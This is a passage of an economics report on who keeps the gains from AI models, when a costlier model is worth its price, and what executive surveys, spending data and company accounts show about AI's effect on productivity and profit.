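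The supplier's share depends on how much competition it faces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a seller with no rivals that sets the price of AI equal to the wage of the workers the AI can replace, so a firm that replaced them would save nothing. In the example, such a supplier could charge nearly the whole $4. Real developers have rivals, and *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) cites evidence of sharp price falls and many new suppliers. It also notes that pass-through can depend on how often firms change their prices and how quickly they see what competitors charge. In one of its treatments, the average price fell by less than the cost.

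### What companies gained from computers

Economists met the same problem when companies bought computers in large numbers. In *Productivity, Business Profitability, and Consumer Surplus*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996) studied 370 large firms and found higher productivity and large benefits to consumers, but no evidence of unusually high profits. The 1994 conference version, *The Three Faces of IT Value*, gives detailed results for 367 firms. Hitt and Brynjolfsson matched an annual survey of computer spending from 1988 to 1992 with the firms' accounts, then measured all three outcomes for the same firms.

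The productivity estimate relates a firm's value added (here, sales minus labor costs) to its computers, other capital and labor. An extra dollar of computer equipment went with about 87 cents more value added a year. That is a high return even for machines that lose value quickly, but the survey counted only hardware, so some of the return may come from software.

Firms with more computer equipment were neither more nor less profitable, measured by return on assets or equity, after allowing for size, sector and year. Their shareholders did slightly worse, but that result came from only one of the five years.

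Hitt and Brynjolfsson used the steep fall in computer prices to estimate the benefit to consumers. Firms bought more computers as prices fell, which indicates how much they valued each additional machine. The value above the purchase price came to $4.1 billion for the sample in 1990. But this calculation is based on what firms would pay for computers, and it assumes that competition passes the benefit on to their customers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson didn't observe whether the firms' own prices fell, so they couldn't confirm that customers received the gain.

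The finding on profit is also weaker than it sounds. If the productivity estimate was right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points to return on assets, which averaged 7.2%. The standard error was 0.95 points, so the test would probably have missed a gain equal to a tenth of profits, as Hitt and Brynjolfsson acknowledged. Their results are consistent with customers getting nearly all the gain or with firms keeping a fair amount of it.

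Banks seem to have lost the gain from cash machines to competition, and the same seems to have happened with the computerized trading that London's stock market introduced in its "big bang". Both created a lot of value, but every competitor could eventually buy the technology. A frontier model is even easier for rivals to get, since most of them can rent it the day it comes out.

### How little innovators keep

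William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated how the gains from innovation in general are divided. In a 2004 paper, he derived equations for the extra profit that firms earn by innovating and fitted them to data on US nonfarm businesses. The idea is that rapid productivity growth would lead to unusually high profits if innovators kept most of the value they created, and mainly to lower prices if they kept little. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) extended the work to major industries.

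The 2004 paper estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gain from their innovations from 1948 to 2001. They kept around 7% at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. If an invention is worth $100 a year to the economy indefinitely, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. With future years discounted at 9%, a rate chosen for this illustration, the innovator's total is about 2.2% of the invention's total value.

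Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century, and it depends on a judgment about how quickly extra profits fade. A drug company with a strong patent can keep far more of the gain. With AI, the innovators are mainly the model developers, and a company that rents a model for its support desk is a user. But Nordhaus used profits from the whole business sector, so lasting extra profits for users should have appeared in his data too. His estimate therefore gives little reason to expect that a firm can keep the gain from a technology anyone can buy.

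### Prices and margins since 2022

Firms that adopted AI early seem to have kept much of the gain so far. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) compares two groups of Italian firms with at least 50 employees: those using AI in 2024, about 11% of those surveyed, and those that considered it unimportant to their business. Between 2016–2022 and 2023–2024, value added per worker rose 5.2% more at the firms using AI. Their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of sales, rose 2.0 percentage points more.

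Neither customers nor workers visibly shared in the gain. Neither the change in selling prices nor labor cost per employee differed significantly between adopters and non-adopters. But adopters expected to raise their prices over the next year by 0.4 points less than non-adopters, so customers may get some of the gain later.

That is roughly what the invented example predicts when only one firm has the model. Nine in ten of the surveyed firms weren't yet using AI, and 28% planned to start within two years, which could push prices down. But the survey counted cloud computing and robotics as AI and did not ask when firms had adopted it. The comparison firms saw no use for AI, so they may also have differed in other ways that affected profit after 2022.

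These are effects of adopting AI. An upgrade probably gives a shorter head start, because a rival without AI may need a year to reorganize its work, while one that already uses it can often switch to the next model in days.

Industry data suggest a larger gain for customers. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared 61 US industries before and after 2022. In 2022 and 2023, annual price growth in the most AI-intensive quarter of industries, relative to the rest, was about 2.3 percentage points lower than the earlier pattern would predict. Labor's share of output fell by 1.1 points a year relative to the other industries, and capital's share, which includes profit, rose by 0.8 points. Taken at face value, these changes favored customers and owners over workers.

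AI probably caused little of this. Survey figures in Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, imply that only about 4% of US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in October 2023. Use was higher in the AI-intensive industries, but a 2.3-point effect on their prices would still be surprisingly large. The comparison also covers only 11 such industries over two years of unusual inflation, and Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim.

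Other evidence on workers' pay is mixed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites a Danish study that found essentially no effect of ChatGPT use on earnings or hours through 2024, and a US study that found small wage gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that European firms that use AI pay higher wages. This may be only because higher-paying firms adopt AI first, as they do in Italy.

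### When sellers can hold their prices

Law firms have kept their fees high even as AI shortens some of the work. Birjandi and Zadeh, who work in employment law and AI risk consulting, report that law firms' revenue rose 13% in 2024 and their net income 17%. At those rates, a firm that began the year with a 40% profit margin would have ended it at about 41.4%. In a survey they cite, every firm said AI had affected its pricing strategy, but only a third had changed how they charge.

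Birjandi and Zadeh cite law firms as a precedent for economic consulting, in which economists analyze evidence for lawsuits. They argue that the consultants' clients can't see which billed hours AI shortened, and that in a high-stakes case they choose an expert more for credibility in court than for price. The same may be true of law firms, but the article doesn't show how much of their extra income came from AI. Demand for lawyers or ordinary rate increases could account for much of it.

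*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that large law firms' revenue grew strongly again in 2025, by 13%, although their billable hours barely changed. In the paper's model, AI improves cheaper firms, which draws price-sensitive clients away from expensive ones. The clients who stay with the expensive firms care less about price, so those firms raise their markups.

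In the simplest version, where the expensive firm doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable markup is one divided by its clients' average price sensitivity, meaning the share of work lost when the hourly rate rises by $1. Suppose that share is 1% for price-sensitive work and 0.2% for the rest. If the firm's work is split evenly between the two, the average is 0.6% and the markup is about $167 an hour. If price-sensitive work shrinks to a fifth of the total, the average falls to 0.36% and the markup rises to about $278.

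But the expensive firm's profit falls in this example, even though its markup rises. Better rivals take some of its work at any given price, and the higher markup recovers only part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that much of the movement of work between law firms began before generative AI, so the model is one possible explanation of the fees.

AI can raise markups more directly when firms use it to set prices. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that firms that adopted AI for pricing had faster growth in sales and markups. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt it, so they might have grown faster anyway. If AI does raise a firm's markup, some of the firm's gain comes from its customers.

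Firms in competitive markets may still keep more of the gain if they use the same model better than their rivals do. The start-ups that learned where to apply AI earned more than others with the same models. *Computing Productivity* (2003) similarly found that the gains from computers came with large, slow investments, including in how work is organized, which a competitor can't buy with access to a model.

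Private data could have a similar effect. A manufacturer with twenty years of repair records might get diagnoses from an AI model that its competitors can't get. It is uncertain how much this protects profit. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) allow for such data in a model of the US economy and still expect wider AI use to make industries less concentrated. The average markup in their model can rise or fall. The International Center for Law & Economics, which argues against broad new AI rules, finds little support for the idea that data lets firms shut out competitors.

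### The cost of standing still

A firm's profit can fall if it keeps the old model while its rivals upgrade. In the invented example, suppose all the rivals upgrade and the price falls to $96. The firm that keeps the old model still has a unit cost of $80, so it earns $16 a unit. If it had upgraded, it would have earned $20, the same as before. Its accounts would have shown no improvement, but it would have earned $4 a unit more than it did with the old model.

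The supplier's fee does not change this logic. If the new model costs each upgrading firm $3 more, the net saving is $1, and passing all of it on to customers lowers the price to $99. Firms that upgrade then earn $20, while the one that doesn't earns $19. Over time, such gaps can decide which firms survive. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) calls productivity one of the best predictors of whether a business survives and grows.

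A firm can't tell from flat profit alone whether an upgrade helped, since profit can stay flat whether or not the model saves anything. To find out, the firm has to check how much labor and other input each unit of output takes, and how its competitors' prices have changed since they upgraded.

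## When is the most capable model worth its price?

A firm should pay for a better model if the extra tasks it completes are worth more than its extra cost. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *V* the value of a success compared with a failure, and *c* the cost of one attempt. An average attempt then earns the firm *pV* − *c*. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the upgrade pays when

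(p₁ − p₀) × V > c₁ − c₀.

At the support desk, a resolved ticket saves $6 of staff time, and the new model resolves 55% of tickets instead of 50%. Suppose the old model costs $0.10 a ticket and the new one $0.20. The additional resolved tickets save an average of 0.05 × $6 = $0.30 per ticket handled, so the desk gains $0.20 per ticket after paying the extra $0.10. It would break even if each resolved ticket saved only $2.

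### Cost per successful task

In its July 2026 scorecard, OpenAI proposed judging AI partly by the cost of each successful task. If the desk counts only model fees, that cost is $0.20 with the old model ($0.10 ÷ 0.50) and about $0.36 with the new one ($0.20 ÷ 0.55). The desk still makes $20,000 more a month with the new model, because it keeps 16 cents less on each resolved ticket but resolves 5,000 more of them. Cost per success reflects how much the desk keeps on each resolved ticket, but not how many tickets the model resolves.

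The full cost that OpenAI recommends also counts staff time. The desk spends $6 to have staff resolve each ticket the model fails. With that included, the average cost per resolved ticket is $3.10 with the old model and $2.90 with the new one, so the better model now correctly ranks first.

Even the full cost per success is misleading when a failure loses revenue. Suppose the same two models answer shoppers' questions, a success is a sale that earns $6, and shoppers who get a poor answer leave. No employee handles the failures, so the full cost per success is again $0.20 for the cheaper model and $0.36 for the other. The cheaper model looks better even though it loses more sales. A firm can avoid this error by also comparing the cost with the value of the outcome, as OpenAI advises.

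The measure works when a firm needs a fixed number of successes and can retry cheaply. A programmer whose tests instantly reject bad code can get code that passes from the old model in two runs, on average, for $0.20. Retrying helps less when a model keeps failing for the same reason. If a ticket depends on a missing delivery record, for example, a third attempt will probably fail too.

Results from Harvey, a maker of legal AI software, show how much the cost per success depends on which costs are included. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* reports that the open model Kimi 2.6 passed 11 of 100 legal tasks and Claude Opus passed 14. The Opus run cost $954. Harvey gives a cost of $84 for a version of Kimi with extra training, and the original probably cost about the same. Each success therefore cost roughly $8 with Kimi and $68 with Opus. But a lawyer has to read all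 100 answers to find the good ones. If each answer takes 15 minutes to read and the lawyer's time costs $200 an hour, reading adds $5,000 to both totals. The cost per success is then $462 for Kimi and $425 for Opus.

Including the cost of the reading doesn't change the break-even point, because that cost is the same for both models. Opus gets three more successes for an extra $870, so it is worth the higher price if each success is worth more than $290, or about an hour and a half of the lawyer's time. The version of Kimi with extra training passed 15 tasks, which would make it the better choice whatever a success is worth. However, its lead of one task in 100 could be luck, and the $84 does not seem to include the cost of the training.

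### Checking and costly errors

A new model can change how long people spend checking its work, and how often a harmful error gets past them. The rule then becomes

(p₁ − p₀) × V > (c₁ − c₀) + (k₁ − k₀) + (e₁ − e₀) × L,

where *k* is the cost of checking one attempt, *e* is the share of attempts with a harmful error that nobody catches, and *L* is the average loss from such an error.

Small changes in checking time can outweigh the model fee. Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour reads every reply before it goes out. If the new model writes longer replies that take 24 more seconds to read, the extra reading costs $0.20 and uses up the desk's whole gain. If the new model is reliable enough that the employee can read only one reply in five, and each takes 30 seconds, the desk saves $0.20 a ticket and doubles its gain. But reading fewer replies also lets more errors through, which raises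 *e*.

Errors can matter even more if the model acts on its own. Suppose a wrong refund costs $50, and the new model issues one on 1.5% of tickets, up from 1%. The extra errors cost $0.25 a ticket, so the upgrade now loses $0.05 a ticket.

OpenAI suggests sorting results into those ready to use, those that need correction and those a person has to finish. The counts help a firm estimate its staff costs, but a wrong refund that nobody notices would count as ready to use. Finding errors like this takes a separate check, such as an audit of a random sample a few weeks later.

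### What the models cost

A newer model is often cheaper than the one it replaces, as with GPT-6.2 Astra. In mid-2026 the software vendor LightSource found the old Claude Opus 4 still on sale at three times the price of its successor. If a new model costs less per attempt and does no worse, switching is profitable no matter how much a success is worth. Choosing between expensive and cheap models on sale at the same time is usually harder.

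| Model | Date of price | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 2,500 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's premium reasoning tier | Mid-2026 | $180 | $0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4 (older) | Mid-2026 | $75 | $0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra (older) | November 2026 | $50 | $0.125 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $40 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $10 | $0.025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mid-2026 | $0.28 | $0.0007 |

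GPT-6.2 Astra costs 7.5 cents more than GPT-6.2 Sol for 2,500 output tokens. If a success is worth $6, Astra's success rate has to be 1.25 percentage points higher than Sol's to cover the difference. If a success is worth $100, less than a tenth of a point is enough. If a success is worth five cents, as the translation of a short product review might be, Astra isn't worth the extra cost even if Sol always fails.

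The comparison assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, but they may not. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.7% of a set of long programming tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at an estimated 36% lower cost. OpenAI is describing its own product, but a firm can check the cost per attempt on its own bills. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) reports that companies' AI bills tripled while token prices fell sharply, because agents use far more tokens per task.

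Price comparisons often describe cheaper models by their share of the best model's capability. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. A firm can't use that 90% in the rule, because the gap between the models may vary by task. For example, a mid-tier model might resolve as many routine refunds as the flagship but almost none of the disputed ones, so its value would depend on how many disputes the refund desk gets.

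According to The Next Web, many companies now buy the cheapest model that meets a minimum quality standard. They can miss out on profit this way. If the support desk set its minimum at 50%, it would keep the old model and give up $0.20 a ticket. Companies also use routers, which send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

One simple version tries the cheap model first and passes its failures to the expensive one. At the desk this saves nothing, because paying 10 cents for every ticket and another 20 cents for the half that fail averages 20 cents per ticket, the same as using the expensive model for all of them. If the cheap model cost 2.5 cents and still resolved half, the average would fall to 12.5 cents. In general, trying the cheap model first saves money when its price is less than its success rate times the expensive model's price, provided that the firm can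 spot failures immediately.

### What buyers choose

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied which models businesses use. Most of their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, and they compared many of the results with records from Microsoft's cloud service. They measured capability with an index from Artificial Analysis.

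In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of OpenRouter tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation, so even programming was well below the best model.

Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses the extra capability does not justify its price. That is plausible for a translation worth a few cents, but their data don't include how often each model succeeded or what a success was worth, so they can't show whether buyers chose well. Many buyers may not have compared models for each use. In any month, more than half of the Microsoft customers relied on a single model, and most of the others relied on one for over 90% of their use. Such firms may be paying too much for easy tasks and getting poor results on hard ones.

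The price users pay is also a poor guide to what an error would cost them. Legal users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, slightly less than translators and about a ninth of what people working on search engine rankings paid. Mistakes in legal work seem unlikely to cost so little. Perhaps these users had simple legal questions, or a cheap model suited them.

Buyers seem to want a better model when it costs no more. New versions of closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, usually cost about the same as the old ones. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and had little effect on other companies' models.

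In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a newer version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put more weight on this demand for capability. They argue, in a passage that appears in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, that firms upgrade as prices fall. In January 2025, half of all tokens went through models scoring at least 0.30. By the end of the year, that threshold had risen to 0.44, while the average price per token stayed fairly stable. Firms could have bought the old level of capability for much less. A shift towards programming could also explain some of this pattern.

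In the 2025 study, open models, which anyone can download and run, cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but the paper's chart shows it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then falling to 25% in December. By July 2026, Chinese models, many of them open, handled roughly 60% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

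OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups. Open models are still rare among the wider group of US businesses that use the spending platform Ramp. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that at most 3.6% of these businesses used them in the summer of 2026.

MIT Sloan describes an estimate that switching to open models wherever they are the better buy would save about $25 billion a year, not counting the cost of switching. A firm like the support desk might still hesitate. An open model at a tenth of the new model's price would save the desk 18 cents a ticket, but switching would lose money if the open model's resolution rate were more than three percentage points lower. Two models with equal benchmark scores could easily differ by that much on one company's tickets.

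Demirer and colleagues also estimate a price elasticity of about 1.1, meaning that a 10% price cut brings about 11% more use. But they compared companies selling access to the same open model, so capability did not vary. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some users, partly on price. The estimate therefore measures how readily use moves to a cheaper seller, not how much buyers would pay for a better model.

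In more recent data, businesses run more than half of their tokens through cheaper models but spend most of their money on frontier models. Ramp found that frontier models handled 45% of its customers' tokens in early September 2026, down from 53% in August. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. YipitData, which tracks large companies' cloud use, saw customers moving towards high-end models around the middle of the year.

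Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheaper, faster models. He may be right, but if each success is worth $6 to a support desk, a small increase in its resolution rate would be enough to justify a better model.

### Supplier revenue and spending caps

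*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This growth suggests that most customers don't think they are wasting their money, but it doesn't measure how much value they get. If a firm pays $1 million for Claude, Anthropic records the same revenue whether the firm gets $3 million of value or $300,000.

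By Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. Most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and investors often let such companies spend for years before they make a profit. The median firm in this 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. For an employee who costs $250,000 a year, $10,200 a month adds 49% to that cost.

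Total revenue doesn't show the effect of upgrades either, because it also rises when new customers sign up or existing ones use the same model more. It can even fall when customers benefit. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers who would have bought the same amount anyway saved the difference.

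Some of the early use was for show. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a spring craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which companies tracked employees' token use on dashboards. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta dropped their token leaderboards in May. When employees compete to use tokens, rising use is a poor measure of the value of their work.

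OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a similar warning about the company's own usage data, calling tokens "an imperfect measure of business value" because a short answer can be worth more than a long one. In June 2026, the top tenth of corporate customers by output tokens per active user generated 8.3 times as many as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI describes these heavy users as pulling away from the rest, but the data don't include sales or profits. Both groups had access to the same models, so access to a better model doesn't explain the gap.

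*How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, an earlier OpenAI report, comes closer to measuring financial value. It describes how OpenAI's Codex saved more than 1,500 engineering hours a month at Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth more than $150,000 a month if Cisco used it for paid work, but the report doesn't give what Cisco paid for tokens. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Supplier revenue would then be better evidence of the models' value, since customers would be paying for results.

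By autumn some large buyers were cutting back. In October 2026 Apple lowered the daily limit on AI spending for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100 for some teams, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) adds that some teams have a limit of $25 and that Apple encourages staff to use cheaper models.

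These caps are weak evidence that frontier models don't pay for themselves. An engineer who costs $250,000 a year costs about $1,000 per working day, so spending $200 a day on AI pays for itself if it raises the value of that day's work by 20%. Apple still allows some engineers that much. Its managers may have doubted the value of the last $100, or they may have had no way to measure it and wanted a smaller bill. A cap also applies regardless of how valuable the work is. An engineer who has reached it can't spend another $100 on a fault that is costing the company $50,000 a day, even though a colleague can spend $200 tidying up old comments.

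Falling prices also make the cut less severe. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in the month before his November update, no doubt partly because customers chose cheaper models. If the prices Apple pays fell as much, $200 would buy about as many tokens as $253 had a month earlier.

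## What do surveys and company accounts show?

Token bills show what firms spent on AI but not what they gained from it, so researchers mostly ask executives. Two surveys from the end of 2025 are the most careful, because central banks helped run them and they draw on standing panels of senior managers. Yet the average productivity gain was 0.29% over three years in one survey and 1.8% in a single year in the other.

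### Two surveys of executives

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the US and the UK, survey staff phone executives to confirm their position and company before adding them to the panel, and executives aren't paid to answer. This matters because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors, who by one estimate can make up as many as 80% of respondents.

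Of the firms surveyed, 69% used some form of AI, a broad category that included robotics and self-driving vehicles. Only 41% used language models to write text. The executives estimated how AI had changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, choosing between a large rise (more than 5%), a small rise, no impact, a small fall and a large fall. Most (89%) chose "no impact". Yotzov and colleagues calculated the average gain of 0.29% by counting small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment.

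On average, the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Sixty percent predict no effect on productivity, while the 12% who predict a gain above 5% account for about 0.9 of the 1.4 percentage points.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance chiefs and other senior financial executives over the same winter. On average, respondents thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a further 3.0% in 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. About 600 respondents came from a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The response rate was 24% among the panel's 2,500 members and 45% among those active in the previous two years. Executives with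 something to say about AI may have been more willing to answer.

### Why the averages differ

The difference in countries doesn't explain the gap, because 91% of the US executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity, and their average gain was also below 0.3%. The method of averaging can't explain all of it either, since at least a quarter of the finance chiefs reported a gain of 1% or more.

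The wording of the questions explains much more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. The finance chiefs rated "output per worker", which could include work that brings in no revenue, such as a faster monthly report. But they also estimated AI's effects on revenue and employment, and Baslandze and colleagues subtracted the employment effect from the revenue effect to get the effect on revenue per worker. For example, if AI raises a firm's revenue by 1% and its headcount by 0.4%, revenue per worker rises by about 0.6%.

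The calculation gives an average gain of 0.6% for 2025, a third of what the finance chiefs reported directly. On this measure, only 10% to 25% of firms gained anything, which is much closer to the four-country result.

The remaining gap, between 0.6% and 0.29%, is small enough for details to matter. The gap would nearly disappear if one finance chief in ten had chosen "little to no change" on revenue instead of a rise of 1% to 5%. The top answer in the second survey, a rise of more than 10%, is also given a higher value than the 7.5% maximum in the first. The different periods make the gap slightly harder to explain, since the three years to 2025 should include any gain made in 2025. Still, both surveys suggest that by the end of 2025 AI had barely changed revenue per worker at most firms.

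Neither survey measured profit, but we can roughly estimate the effect. If a firm with $46 million in revenue sells 0.6% more with the same staff, it takes in an extra $276,000. With a contribution margin of 30%, it keeps about $83,000 of that before paying for the AI. If its operating profit was $4.6 million, the extra $83,000 would raise it by 1.8%, which the firm could easily attribute to an ordinary good year.

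The surveys can't show the effect of upgrading to a better model. Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026) prints all the questions, and none is about which model a firm uses or when it last changed models. The closest available measure is how much each firm spent on AI. Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had gains in revenue per worker about one percentage point higher than firms that didn't. Among firms that invested, those that spent more did not reliably gain more that year. For 2026, bigger spenders expected bigger gains, by about 0.3 percentage points for each doubling of spending. Even if those gains occur, they may have little to do with better models, because a firm can double its spending by buying the same model for twice as many people.

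Yotzov and colleagues surveyed UK firms twice. In early 2025, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%. Better models may have raised their expectations, but so might a year of news coverage or seeing what competitors were doing.

### How many firms report a return?

Consultancies tend to publish the share of firms that report a return rather than the average gain. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 37% attributed at least some of their employer's operating profit to AI. Among those who used AI in their own work, more than a quarter were mid-level managers or employees without a management role, who may never see the figures needed to judge this. McKinsey, which ran the survey, also sells advice on using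 AI.

Eighty percent of the people who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. People judge their own speed poorly, as METR's trial showed, so the 80% may be too high. But even if every answer is right, the two figures are compatible, because an accountant can finish the accounts a day early without adding to the firm's profit.

McKinsey got almost the same share, 39%, in the summer of 2025. Over the following year, much better models came out, and the share of large organizations using agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40%. The nearly unchanged share is only weak evidence against the idea that better models raise profit, because the survey question would miss most such effects. A firm where AI contributed 1% of profit in 2025 and 4% in 2026 would be counted the same way in both years.

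The survey also identifies "high performers," who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Their share stayed at about 6%. Only 92 respondents were in this group in 2026, so a rise of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Among high performers, 18% said that cost had limited their use of coding agents, compared with 6% of other respondents. Perhaps the firms that gain most from these agents also most want to use more of them.

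The best-known claim in the other direction is that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that works on infrastructure for AI agents. The report drew on interviews at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses collected at industry conferences, and a review of about 300 public projects. It defined success as a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, as reported by users or executives.

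The report's own figures don't support the widely repeated claim that "95% of pilots fail." It found that 60% of organizations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes the 80% that never ran one. More organizations, nearly 40%, reported deploying a general chatbot. The report recommended agents that learn from use, the kind of system that NANDA's own work supports.

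Other surveys report positive results. In 2025, the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a consultancy, surveyed about 800 decision-makers at large US companies, and roughly three-quarters said generative AI was already earning a positive return. Deloitte, which like McKinsey sells advice on AI, surveyed more than 3,000 business leaders for its 2026 report. Twenty percent said they were already increasing revenue with AI, while 74% hoped to do so.

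These percentages can't be ranked or averaged, because each is based on a different definition of success and a different group of firms. Suppose a company with $100 million in revenue and $10 million in operating profit uses AI to cut its spending on outside contractors by $500,000 a year, after paying for the model. In the four-country survey, its chief executive should answer "no impact," since neither sales nor headcount has changed. In the finance chiefs' survey, the answer would be "little to no change," since the saving is about half a percent of costs. But the saving adds 5% to operating profit, so if the company calls that significant, McKinsey could count it among its high performers. NANDA would count the project as a success if the saving came from a tool built for the job, but might not if employees had used an ordinary chatbot.

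### Official figures on AI use

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ just as widely.

| Source | What counts as using AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% of US businesses |
| Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% of US businesses in its data |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Current use of any listed technology | November 2025 | 78% of US firms surveyed |
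| Tinkoff and colleagues | Regular use in at least one function | May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents worldwide |

The Census Bureau figure, charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, comes closest to describing all US businesses, most of which are small. For firms with at least 250 employees, Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% over the six surveys to early October in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32% of all employees. Ramp's higher figure covers customers of its spending platform. It misses free tools and counts subscriptions that staff rarely open, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

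The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its AI survey twice, which complicates comparisons over time. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10% to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey, explaining the old name in brackets. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they use AI then rose to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

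The Bureau has twice asked how AI affected employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Models improved a lot in between, so if upgrades strongly affected headcount, we might expect more firms to report a change in the second survey. But many firms had only just started using AI by then, and their light use could hide larger effects at experienced firms. The Bureau's question about use also doesn't distinguish businesses that use a two-year-old chatbot from those that run the latest agents.

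### What company accounts add

Company accounts avoid relying on executives' guesses about AI's effect, but they don't record which firms use AI, so researchers have to match them with another source. Yotzov and colleagues did this for their UK firms. Firms that were larger, paid more, and had higher value added per employee were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. This doesn't show that AI made them more productive, because well-run firms may adopt new technology sooner. Yotzov and colleagues also didn't compare profit margins, though the matched accounts would be a natural place to start.

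The Italian study described earlier did compare margins, which rose more at firms using AI. But it too recorded only whether a firm used AI in 2024, so it can't separate firms that upgraded promptly from those that kept an old model.

Share prices react much faster than accounts. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Eisfeldt and others, which found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, firms whose employees did work that AI could affect gained about 5% in value relative to other firms. Investors evidently expected higher profits, but share prices can't show whether those profits arrived. Researchers could repeat the study for each major model release, but prices would react only to improvement that investors hadn't already expected.

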